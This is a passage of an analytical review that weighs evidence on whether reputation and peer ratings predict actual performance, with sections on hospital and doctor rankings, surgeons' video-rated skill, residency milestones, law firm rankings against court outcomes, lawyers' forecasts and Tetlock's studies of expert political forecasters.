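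HealthGrades, a company that rates hospitals mainly from records of patients' outcomes, did better in the same comparison. Patients at its top hospitals had 22 to 29% lower odds of dying in all four operations, and for two of them a clear advantage remained after the adjustment for volume. The test may somewhat overstate how well HealthGrades does, since its ratings draw on the same kind of Medicare records as the test uses.

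If specialists who name the best hospitals aren't tracking survival, they may be tracking research. Prasad and Goldstein (2014), in *US News and World Report Cancer Hospital Rankings*, collected five years of data on grants and clinical trials for the 50 top-ranked cancer hospitals. Each of their 11 measures of research output explained between 41% and 80% of the variation in reputation, and together they explained 93%. A few famous centers probably account for much of this close fit, because a straight line fits well when a few very large institutions lie far from the rest. One hospital received nominations from 67.7% of the specialists, while three-quarters of the hospitals received 7% or less.

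Prasad and Goldstein say their result counters the charge that reputation is subjective, and in a narrow sense they are right. Cancer specialists meet at conferences and read one another's trials, so they know who does a lot of research. They have less opportunity to see how other hospitals care for ordinary patients. Prasad and Goldstein did not test the quality of care, and they warn that their findings don't make the rankings valid or useful. A patient who wants an experimental drug might still choose well by reputation.

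### What a "Top Doctors" list has and has not shown

Castle Connolly, a private research firm, compiles one of the best-known American lists. It draws on more than 50,000 healthcare providers and executives and receives over 100,000 nominations a year, from which a team led by doctors selects the winners (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018, *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*). The firm doesn't take payment for a listing, though some doctors have complained publicly that colleagues lobby for nominations. The team can remove some bad choices, but the procedure doesn't require nominators to have watched the nominee work.

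McGrath and colleagues compared the list with patients' online reviews in ten large US cities. They found no overall difference in average rating between the 1,142 listed doctors and the others. Listed doctors did have higher ratings in family medicine, internal medicine, pediatrics and allergy, where patients spend more time talking to the doctor. The study treated the list as the standard for judging patients' reviews. Because it compared one kind of reputation with another, it can't show whether the listed doctors keep more patients alive. Hartz and colleagues did examine patient survival, but only for heart surgeons and with different surveys from decades ago.

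Online reviews, a kind of client vote, also seem to carry little information about surgical results. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike and colleagues, 2016) covers 590 heart surgeons with online ratings, out of the 614 whose death rates five US states publish. The correlation between rating and risk-adjusted death rate was −0.06 and not statistically significant. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5, so there was little to distinguish one surgeon from another, and the median surgeon had only four reviews. Death rates for individual surgeons are also noisy. The study can therefore rule out a close relationship but not a weak one. Patients are unconscious during the operation, and their reviews may reflect waiting times or bedside manner.

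Better information doesn't necessarily change where patients go. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* describes a review by the health researchers Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of New York's published results for bypass surgery. The risk of death was about 50% lower with higher-performing surgeons or at higher-rated hospitals, but hospitals did not gain market share after good reports or lose it after bad ones.

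### Twenty surgeons on video

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues recruited 20 surgeons in Michigan who perform gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. Each surgeon sent one video of a typical operation. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, scored each video for several aspects of technique on a scale from 1 to 5. The videos' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

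Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the surgeons' scores with outcomes in a statewide register of 10,343 patients, which outside auditors check. Among patients of the five lowest-scoring surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% among patients of the five highest-scoring. The low scorers also took 137 minutes per operation, compared with 98 for the high scorers, and more than twice as many of their patients had to return to the hospital. The death rates were 0.26% for the low scorers and 0.05% for the high scorers, a difference of probably a handful of deaths.

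The surgeons volunteered and chose their own videos, so the raters may have seen each surgeon on a good day. The scores still separated safe surgeons from less safe ones, which makes the result more impressive. However, raters can't judge a surgeon's consistency from one recording, and five surgeons at each end is a very small number. Many of the operations in the register also probably took place before the videos. This would be a serious flaw in the stock analysts' awards, where voters can copy past results, but these raters did not know who was operating, so they could not have been repeating what they had heard about the surgeon's record.

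Differences in how much the surgeons practised are a more serious complication. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) later reported in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* that the top-scoring surgeons performed an average of 240 weight-loss operations a year and the bottom-scoring surgeons 105. A hospital could have learned some of what the raters told it by counting operations. The raters may have seen the effects of practice, or patients and referring doctors may have chosen the more skilful surgeons.

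Other small studies have mostly supported the link between observed skill and results. Stulberg, Huang and Kreutzer (2020), in *Association between surgeon technical skills and patient outcomes*, used videos of 17 surgeons removing part of the colon. Patients of surgeons with higher skill scores had fewer complications and unplanned reoperations, and fewer of them died or became seriously ill. Differences in skill accounted for more than 25% of the variation in outcomes, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. With only 17 surgeons, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.8.

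A study of robot-assisted kidney surgery relied less on a single performance. According to Healio's *Video evaluation of robot-assisted partial nephrectomy may help assess surgical skill* (2024), ten surgeons each supplied seven videos, which the researchers cut into 127 clips covering six steps of the operation. At least three surgeons scored each clip without knowing whose it was. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* reports that patients of higher-scoring surgeons lost less blood, went home sooner and were less likely to have cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. With ten surgeons and many outcomes, some of these findings could be due to chance or one unusual surgeon.

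The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists 12 studies that compared such scores with patients' outcomes. In one of them, Mackenzie and colleagues had assessors pass or fail colon surgeons from two videos. Among 171 patients, complications followed 8.7% of operations by surgeons who passed and 25% of those by surgeons who failed. These results all link better ratings to better outcomes, but small studies that find no link are less likely to be published.

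### A good score for one operation

Birkmeyer thought that hospitals could use ratings like these to decide which surgeons may perform a procedure, and medical boards to recertify surgeons (Medical Xpress, 2013). In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) objected that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, and that the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery.

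Varban and colleagues examined how Michigan surgeons whom peers had rated on gastric bypass performed in sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler weight-loss operation that removes much of the stomach without rerouting the gut. The top-rated surgeons operated faster, but their patients did not have measurably fewer complications. Complications followed 5.7% of the top-rated surgeons' sleeve operations, compared with 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group.

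Even for gastric bypass, the ratings did not predict every outcome patients might care about. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016), among 3,631 patients, weight loss after a year was almost the same whether the surgeon had scored in the top or bottom quarter.

| Result for patients of 20 surgeons rated on one gastric bypass video | Top quarter for skill | Bottom quarter for skill |
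|---|---|---|
| Complications after gastric bypass | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Reoperation after gastric bypass | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Excess weight lost a year after gastric bypass | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes resolved a year after gastric bypass | 72.8% | 78.8% |

The last row shows a statistically significant difference in favor of the low-scoring surgeons, but Scally and colleagues compared several outcomes, so this one may be due to chance. A plausible explanation for the other rows is that technique determines whether the operation itself goes wrong, while weight loss depends more on how the patient lives afterwards and how much stomach the surgeon leaves. In cancer surgery, good technique may have longer-lasting benefits. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports that Brajcich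 and colleagues found significantly better long-term survival among patients of higher-rated colon surgeons.

The ratings may have failed to carry over to the sleeve operation because the raters had watched a different procedure, or because the sleeve is easy enough that weaker surgeons also do it safely. A later study can help to decide between these explanations because its raters watched sleeve operations. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) collected videos from 25 surgeons. The scores ranged from 2.73 to 4.60, so peers still saw large differences in technique. But the correlation between scores and overall complications was 0.213, which was not significant and, if anything, suggested that higher-rated surgeons had more complications.

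That favors the second explanation, with some reservations. With only 25 surgeons, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the sample can reliably reveal only strong relationships. The best-rated surgeons also did better on some specific problems. Their patients needed reoperations in 0.24% of cases, compared with 0.92% for the lowest-rated surgeons, and had serious bleeding less often. Skill may well matter in the sleeve operation, but serious problems are so rare that most patients do well with either group.

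DuCoin (2025), in *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video*, summarizes a more recent test in which specialist surgeons watched videos of robotic sleeve operations and could not predict the complications. But one patient's outcome, like a single forecast, is much harder to predict than a surgeon's record over hundreds of cases, so this test alone does not show that watching surgeons is useless.

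But ratings do sometimes carry over from one procedure to another. Stulberg and colleagues found that surgeons who scored well on a colon operation also had better results in other kinds of operation. Until someone works out when this happens, it is safer to rate surgeons on the procedure they will perform.

### Supervisors against examinations

A supervisor who has worked with a young doctor for three years has seen far more of that doctor's work than one video shows. In the United States, newly qualified doctors train for several years in hospital programs called residencies, where a committee rates them twice a year on "milestones" such as medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism and communication. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) has used these ratings since 2013. They are loosely peer ratings of observed work, but the raters know whom they are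 rating and may have to keep working with that person.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared the committees' ratings with scores on the internal medicine certification exam. It followed 6,898 doctors who finished training between 2016 and 2018 and became hospitalists, who look after patients admitted to hospital. The data covered 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients. The study compared doctors working at the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

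Patients whose doctor had an exam score in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor was in the bottom quarter. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to the hospital within seven days. Patients of doctors with high overall milestone ratings were 2.7% more likely to die than patients of doctors with low ratings, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. Even the milestone rating for medical knowledge, which is supposed to measure much the same thing as the exam, predicted none of the outcomes.

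The advantage of a high exam score is small in absolute terms. About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. Over 30 days, the reduction in deaths was 3.5%, and there was no significant reduction in readmissions.

Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the exam. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Gray argued that a good standardized exam can be more informative than evaluators' subjective judgments. ABIM's interest in that conclusion is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and one of the study's co-authors was a Harvard professor. Brateanu, Auron and colleagues (2024) discussed the study in letters to *JAMA*, which had published it, and Gray and a co-author replied.

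A more detailed objection is that some committees are more lenient than others. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* (2025) used national data from obstetrics and gynecology to show that some programs give much higher knowledge ratings than their residents' exam scores suggest, while others give much lower ones. Some committees give a resident the same score for every skill. Suppose one resident gets 3.8 in a program where the average is 4.2, and another gets 3.6 where the average is 3.2. The first has the higher rating but is below their program's average, while the second is above theirs. The article recommends measuring each resident against the program's average and describes analyses that ignore program differences as inherently limited.

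Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, but this doesn't solve the problem, because doctors at one hospital may have trained in many different programs. Leniency could therefore have hidden some real information in the ratings. But subtracting the program's average also removes any real difference between good and bad programs. A hospital that is hiring sees the raw rating, so the exam may still be the better guide for the hospital.

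Some evidence from surgery supports the milestones. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, found that ratings near the end of training were associated with surgeons' early-career complication rates when repairing a weakened section of the main artery. Several of Smith's colleagues worked for the ACGME, so on both sides of this dispute some researchers had a stake in the assessment that their results favored.

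Other studies have had mixed results, as Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*. In general surgery, Kendrick and colleagues found no relation between combined milestone ratings and complications or deaths within 30 days. Wirtalla and colleagues used machine learning to search through many patterns in the data, and found that some individual ratings did predict patients' outcomes. Such a search can turn up accidental patterns, so its findings need checking on new doctors.

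Chen and colleagues found that milestone ratings predict what patients think of a doctor. They matched the ratings 1,349 doctors received six months before the end of training with 87,885 patient surveys from the doctors' first year of independent practice. Among doctors rated higher for communication, an average of 83.2% of patients gave the best possible overall rating, compared with 79.7% among those rated lower. The gap is about 0.4 of the standard deviation across doctors. It remained after they adjusted for each program's average rating, so lenient committees are unlikely to explain it.

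The sample included only a small share of the 51,147 doctors with ratings, mostly because the survey company did not operate where the others worked. Two-thirds of those included were in family medicine. An earlier study of 9,340 doctors, described in VUMC News (2023), similarly found that those with low ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of work. The ACGME, whose staff co-wrote the 2025 study, acknowledges in *Study Links Higher Milestones Ratings to Better Patient Experience* (2025) that the link with clinical outcomes needs more research.

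Supervisors can watch a resident explain a diagnosis and see how the patient reacts, so it makes sense that they can predict patients' opinions. They rarely learn how many deaths a resident's decisions prevented. Everyone who takes an exam gets the same kind of questions and is marked in the same way, which may be why exams measure knowledge better than a committee can.

Later data support the exam results, though the exam board again ran the study. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospitalists who took its continuing test of medical knowledge in 2022 and 2023. Across more than 260,000 hospital stays, patients of higher-scoring doctors were less likely to die or return to the hospital within seven days. Such studies may understate how informative exams are. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the US licensing exams, notes that people who fail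 never become practicing doctors, so the data contain no results for the weakest candidates.

### How much the contrast can bear

Comparing Hartz and colleagues with Birkmeyer and colleagues doesn't show that doctors can recognize skill only when they see it in action, because the two studies differ in other ways too. Hartz and colleagues studied heart surgery, counted deaths, and compared nominated surgeons with everyone else. Birkmeyer and colleagues studied stomach surgery, counted mainly complications, and compared the top-rated quarter of a group of volunteers with the bottom-rated quarter.

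Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. If the middle half of the Michigan surgeons had a complication rate midway between the two extremes, and all the surgeons had equal numbers of patients, comparing the top quarter with everyone else would give 5.2% against about 11%, which is still a large gap. The heart surgeons' results also differed, with death ratios ranging from 0.87 to 1.34 depending on how often the surgeon operated, but the nominations didn't reflect this.

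It's harder to tell whether the video ratings worked because the raters watched a particular operation, because they didn't know who was performing it, or because the researchers averaged at least ten opinions. Milestone committees watch residents closely but know who they are, and their ratings have a mixed record in predicting clinical results. Watching may therefore not be enough without anonymity or a common standard, but committees also rate much broader qualities than how someone handles a surgical stapler.

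In a proper test, the same surgeons would nominate colleagues and score anonymous videos, and researchers would compare the nominations and scores with later results in the same operation. *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality* describes a plan for a similar study, in which trained assessors would score recorded bypass operations by 36 heart surgeons at six hospitals. The researchers would compare the scores with the surgeons' complication rates over the previous two years. If they also asked colleagues to name the best of the 36, they could directly compare nominations with ratings of observed work in bypass surgery, the operation that Hartz and colleagues studied.

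## Prestige rankings of law firms and lawyers' own forecasts

A company facing a lawsuit can choose among thousands of law firms, and several publications rank them. Researchers have had trouble checking these rankings against firms' records in court. Judges' opinions show who won a case, but in free text, and Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn’t Enough* notes that turning thousands of opinions into usable data took too much labor until AI could do it. Large comparisons of firms' reputations with their court records are therefore recent.

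### What the rankings count

The best-known American ranking, the Vault 100, comes from a survey of associates, the salaried lawyers below the rank of partner. Vault (2026) collected scores from more than 20,000 of them for the latest edition. According to *Who Are the Best Law Firms?* (Bates, Lv and Neyland, 2024), associates score other firms from 1 to 10 on how prestigious it is to work there, skipping any they don't know. The result is close to a peer nomination. Vault doesn't ask about the quality of a firm's service, and associates may never have seen the firms they score in court.

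Prestige can also change for reasons that have little to do with legal skill. Paul, Weiss fell from eighth place to thirteenth in 2026, and *Vault 100 Rankings* (2026), from the legal news site Above the Law, linked shifts in that year's list to some firms' dealings with President Trump.

Chambers, which publishes legal directories, consults clients when it ranks law firms. According to its *How law firm rankings are decided* (2026), a firm submits its recent work and a list of referees. Researchers interview some of the referees, ask other lawyers about the firm, and place it in a band from 1 to 6. Since firms propose their own referees, unhappy clients are probably underrepresented.

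| Ranking | What decides a firm's place | Asks clients? |
|---|---|---|
| Vault 100 | Prestige scores from associates at other firms | No |
| Chambers | Editors' judgment of submissions, interviews and market reputation | Yes |
| Best Law Firms | Surveys of clients and lawyers, plus data from the firm | Yes |
| Am Law 100 | Revenue, profits and partners' pay | No |
| ALM Global 200 | Revenue, profits and growth in headcount | No |
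| NLJ 500 | Number of lawyers | No |
| Embroker 300 | Technology, environmental and employment practices, access to justice | No |

Asking clients about law firms doesn't guarantee that a ranking separates good firms from bad ones. Of the 16,545 firms eligible for the 2023 edition of Best Law Firms, 10,358 received a first-tier ranking in at least one field or city.

### Lawsuits as matches between firms

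In *Data-driven law firm rankings to reduce information asymmetry in legal disputes*, Mojon, Mahari and Lera (2025) compared three of these lists with results from 60,540 civil cases in US federal district courts. They trained language models on 31,222 cases with official records, then used the models to extract the winner and case type from judges' opinions. They treated each lawsuit as a match between the plaintiff's firm and the defendant's, and estimated each firm's skill from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. When a side had several firms, they paired each one with every firm on the other side.

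Counting wins alone would favor firms that mostly defend, because defendants won between 70% and 86% of cases, depending on the type. The model therefore gives the defendant a head start, ε, which differs by type of case. If the plaintiff's firm A has score S_A and the defendant's firm B has score S_B, the chance that A is the favorite is

F = 1 / (1 + exp(−[S_A − (S_B + ε)])).

Favorites sometimes lose. The model allows for this with a second number, q, the chance that the favorite wins, so that

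P(A wins) = qF + (1 − q)(1 − F).

Suppose firm A, with a score of 1.0, represents the plaintiff in a contract dispute against firm B, with a score of 0.5. For contract disputes, Mojon and colleagues estimated ε = 1.66 and q = 0.96. The difference is 1.0 − (0.5 + 1.66) = −1.16, which makes F about 0.24. A's chance of winning is then 0.96 × 0.24 + 0.04 × 0.76, or about 26%. A will probably lose despite its higher score, but its chance is better than the 19% it would have against a firm with the same score. If A were defending against B instead, its chance would be about 86%.

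Mojon and colleagues fitted the scores to the earliest 80% of cases. Most firms appeared in too few cases to score reliably, so they removed the least active firms until 2,064 remained. They then predicted the outcomes of later cases between those firms.

The scores had almost no correlation with a firm's position on the Vault, ALM Global 200 or Embroker lists. Mojon and colleagues tested how well each list predicted the winner of a case. Always picking the defendant would have been right 83% of the time, so they discarded enough defendants' wins that each side won half the remaining cases. On these balanced sets, the outcome-based scores were right nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Embroker's list beat guessing by less than 3 percentage points, and the Vault and ALM lists did slightly worse than guessing.

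### What the lawsuit data leave out

According to the study's abstract, "existing reputation-based rankings correlate poorly with actual litigation success". But only one of the three lists, Vault's, is a survey of opinion, so the evidence about reputation comes from that list alone. It covers 100 firms, ranked by young lawyers as places to work. ALM ranks firms by money and growth, and Embroker by innovation. None of the three is based on a survey of clients.

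The main text dates all three lists to 2022, but an appendix dates the Vault survey to early 2013, the year that separates the cases used for fitting from those used for testing. Both date the ALM and Embroker lists to 2022, years after the test period began, so those two lists were not really forecasts of the test cases.

The comparison with the outcome-based scores is also uneven, because Mojon and colleagues tested each ranking on a different set of cases. Vault's list can predict a winner only when both firms are on it, and two elite firms may be closely matched. The outcome-based scores covered less famous firms too, and differences in skill among those may be larger and easier to detect. A fairer test would use both rankings on the same cases. As with the top 50 hospitals, a low correlation within an elite list doesn't show whether the firms on it are better than the thousands that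 aren't.

Noise in the scores probably doesn't explain the lack of correlation. When Mojon and colleagues simulated lawsuits between firms of known skill, the model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true one. But the simulation paired firms at random and assumed that the model was right about how lawsuits work. Most real firms specialize in one side, which makes it hard to distinguish a skilled defense firm from one that simply benefits from defending.

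Injury and other tort cases show the difficulty. The estimated head start there is only 0.32, which would give a defendant about a 58% chance against an equally good firm. Defendants actually won 85% of the tort cases in the full data. Defense firms may be much better than plaintiffs' firms in these cases, or their scores may include some of the advantage of being on the defending side. (Mojon and colleagues estimated the head start from the more active firms only, which may also account for part of the gap.)

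The scores also rest on less data than the headline figure suggests. Removing less active firms left 8,687 cases for fitting and 2,292 for testing. The 8,687 cases produced 63,115 pairings, about seven per case, but pairings from the same case share a single result, so a few cases with many firms could strongly influence the scores.

Errors in the outcome labels are a smaller concern. The language model identified the winner correctly in just over 91% of the cases used to check it. If its mistakes are unrelated to which firms are involved, they make every ranking look less predictive than it is. They could still matter for the balanced test, because plaintiffs' wins are rare. If defendants won 830 of 1,000 cases, misreading 5% of their wins would add about 42 false plaintiffs' wins to the 170 real ones.

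Settlements could affect the results more, because most disputes settle and the data include only cases with a published opinion. A prestigious firm might settle its strong cases on good terms and take only the doubtful ones to judgment, so its court record would understate the quality of its work. Mojon and colleagues reply that the two sides bargain with the likely verdict in mind, so firms that win in court should also get better settlements. That is plausible, but they have no settlement data to test it.

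Strong firms may also attract weak cases, as admired surgeons may attract the sickest patients. Mojon and colleagues think this is uncommon, because few clients know enough to match firms to cases and companies tend to stay with the firms they already use. But firms also choose their cases, and a plaintiffs' firm that is paid only if it wins has reason to turn away weak claims. It could earn a high score by choosing strong cases, and a client with a weak claim would gain little from hiring it.

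So Vault's ranking is probably a poor guide to which of two elite firms will win in court. The study doesn't show that clients' opinions of their lawyers are equally uninformative.

### Results for clients outside court

Many prestigious firms earn much of their income from deals rather than trials. According to the review by Bates and colleagues, studies of mergers have generally found that companies with "top" law firms got better returns or were more likely to complete the deal. But researchers defined "top" in different ways, including by market share and fees. Badawi and Webber used the Legal 500, a directory that, like Chambers, gathers opinions from clients and other lawyers, along with a list of the plaintiffs' firms that had won the largest settlements. Their study comes closest to testing client-rated firms, but it doesn't isolate what the clients' opinions add. Companies with promising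 deals may also be more likely to hire famous lawyers. There appear to be no direct tests of whether a Chambers band or a client's review predicts a lawyer's later results.

The evidence from initial public offerings is less favorable to prestige. Companies usually sell their shares too cheaply in these offerings, and the shares rise by an average of 18% on the first day. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work in which law firms with higher prestige on the American Lawyer or Vault lists were associated with larger underpricing. Another study in their review found smaller underpricing when the investment banks selling the shares used elite law firms, defined by profit per partner.

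Bates and colleagues built their own ranking of law firms from companies that went public between 1996 and 2016. They ranked firms by how likely their clients were to face a shareholder lawsuit within three years, after adjusting for the company's age, industry, market conditions and other factors. The top five firms have identical estimates and had handled only 10 to 15 share sales each, probably because none of their clients was sued. If one client in ten normally faces a lawsuit, a firm with 12 clients has about a 28% chance of avoiding any by luck. The same problem made one-year rankings of stock analysts unreliable. But Neyland reports in *Who Are the Best Law Firms?* that clients of firms with fewer lawsuits also got better prices for their shares, which is some sign of real skill.

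### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Clients also rely on lawyers to forecast their chance of winning when they decide whether to settle or fight. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers from 44 US states about a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and gave the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers later interviewed 481 of them about what had happened.

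On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goals, and 57% did. The individual forecasts were much less useful than this modest gap suggests. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less averaged 27%, yet 48% succeeded. Civil lawyers who put their chances at roughly 75% or more averaged 81%, but only 63% succeeded. If everyone in that confident group had said 81%, the group's Brier score would be about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

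Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were the most overconfident. They expected to succeed in 65% of cases but succeeded in 52%. Lawyers for civil defendants also expected to succeed in 65% and did so in 63%.

Experience made almost no difference to how realistic lawyers' estimates were. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice gave an average estimate of 63% and succeeded in 55% of cases, while less experienced lawyers gave 65% and succeeded in 57%. Both groups were clearly overconfident when their estimates were high. Experienced lawyers may have had harder cases, and the study did not measure standing among clients or colleagues, which is not the same as years in practice. But it offers little support for assuming that a senior lawyer gives more realistic odds. An earlier Dutch study by Malsch, which Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe, suggests that specialization may matter more. Lawyers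 who handled more cases a year in one field were better calibrated, while years in practice again did not help.

Lawyers may learn little from experience because they misremember their forecasts. In the later interviews, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had achieved the goal they originally stated. Two-thirds of those who fell short were somewhat or very pleased with the result. Having lawyers list possible reasons for failure before giving an estimate did not reduce their overconfidence.

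The study's analysis omits 378 of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because their trials were postponed. Postponed cases may differ from the rest. The lawyers also set their own goals, so one who aimed low could meet the goal more easily than a better lawyer who aimed high.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from taking a side. Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) and Babcock and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned students to one side of a dispute, and the students tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case. Lawyers also have a commercial reason to sound confident, since clients may prefer it. A client who wants realistic odds might do better to ask a lawyer who isn't working on the case.

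### Experts against a model at the Supreme Court

Even lawyers with no client in a case can forecast poorly. *Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected experts' predictions for every case argued before the US Supreme Court in its 2002 term. The experts were appellate lawyers and legal scholars who specialized in the relevant areas of law (*Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*). The project compared their predictions with those of a statistical model that used general characteristics of each case and ignored its particular law and facts. Both sets of predictions were made before oral argument.

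The model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision in 75% of cases, compared with 59.1% for the experts. The Court hears only about 70 to 80 cases in a term, so chance alone could move the model's figure by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The Court also usually reverses more decisions than it affirms, so part of the model's advantage could come from following that base rate more closely than the experts did.

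The experts did comparatively better in cases about judicial power, and they were best at predicting the votes of the most ideologically extreme justices. They had trouble with the centrists, whose votes often decide close cases. The main comparison is between experts and a model, so it can't show whether the most eminent experts forecast better than the others. It does show that credentials did not guarantee that a specialist would beat a fairly simple formula.

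### Bar association ratings of judges

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organization, rates nominees for federal judgeships on integrity, professional competence and judicial temperament. The political scientist Maya Sen found no meaningful difference between judges with high and low ratings in how often higher courts later overturned their decisions, according to the University of Rochester's *Women, minority judicial nominees receive lower ratings*. *Quality in measurement matters* reports that another researcher, Lott, found no relationship between the ratings and how often judges were cited.

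Sen examined the ratings for 1,770 nominations to district courts between 1960 and 2012. Women were 19 percentage points less likely to receive a high rating than men with comparable education and professional experience (WIA Report, *Do American Bar Association Ratings Serve to Unfairly Exclude Women*, 2014). Nominees rated "not qualified" were 35 points less likely to be confirmed, so a rating that doesn't predict performance can still affect who gets the job.

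Reversals are an imperfect measure of a judge's work. They depend partly on which cases the losing side appeals and on who sits on the higher court, and they don't measure honesty or patience. The ratings are also noisy and bunched towards the top of the scale, as *Quality in measurement matters* points out, which makes any real relationship harder to detect. Only confirmed judges have reversal rates, so, as with the medical licensing exams, the data leave out rejected candidates and may understate how informative the ratings are.

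## Fame and standing among political and scientific forecasters

Specialists who study the Supreme Court don't always predict its decisions well, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found much the same among specialists in world politics. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports this work and also compares experts whom the media seek out with those they ignore. It is the usual source for the claim, repeated in newspapers, that famous experts forecast worse than obscure ones, but its figures support a weaker claim.

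### Twenty years of expert predictions

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and many agreed to take part only if they stayed anonymous. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, according to the summary in *Expert Political judgment* on jasoncollins.blog. A newspaper column quoted by Marquette Law School puts the total at 82,000, probably because each prediction consisted of three probabilities, which were counted separately.

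Tetlock mostly asked the experts whether something would go up, go down or stay about the same. They divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. He set numerical boundaries so that nobody could dispute the answer. For example, he might ask whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. He then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the things that happen from those that don't.

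The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting that recent trends would continue. Formal statistical models beat all the experts. In an interview with Van Nuys (2005), *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, Tetlock said that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 65 to 70% of the time. Experts on Russia did about as well as experts on South Africa at forecasting either country.

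Tetlock found virtually no difference in forecasting skill between experts with and without doctorates, policy experience or access to classified information. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock write that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add "disconcertingly close to zero" predictive value to what an attentive reader of a good newspaper already knows. Knowledge did help up to a point, since the experts clearly outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

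Some experts were consistently better forecasters than others, so their reputations could have reflected skill. In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their specialty. The better forecasters differed from the rest in how they thought. Experts who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them, whom Tetlock called "foxes", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything.

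Hedgehogs also took more credit than foxes for correct forecasts and learned less from wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence in a theory. After a correct forecast, foxes changed their confidence by 60% of that amount and hedgehogs by 80%. After a wrong one, foxes changed theirs by 59% and hedgehogs by 19%.

Foxes stayed ahead of hedgehogs even when Tetlock adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true. These adjustments address the objection that the scoring punishes boldness. According to LeCompte, the gap closed only with an implausibly generous allowance for near misses.

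### How strong the fame result is

CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reported that fame was the only consistent difference Tetlock had found between good and bad forecasters, and that the most famous did worst. The column that Marquette Law School quotes makes the same claim. But Gardner and Tetlock say that the difference lay in style of thinking, and the statements about fame in Tetlock's book are mostly about overconfidence. For example, Menand's *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes the book as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

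Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts who tended to weigh one side against the other were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less often in the limelight (0.28). If we split the experts into halves by how balanced their thinking is, and again by how famous they are, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 59% of the less balanced half would also be in the more famous half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Consistent with this, Tetlock told Van Nuys that hedgehogs seemed "somewhat more famous".

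If style of thinking were the only link between fame and overconfidence, their correlation would be about 0.10 (0.28 × 0.37). The true figure may be higher, because the media may also favour confident people whatever their style of thinking. Tetlock thinks causation runs both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

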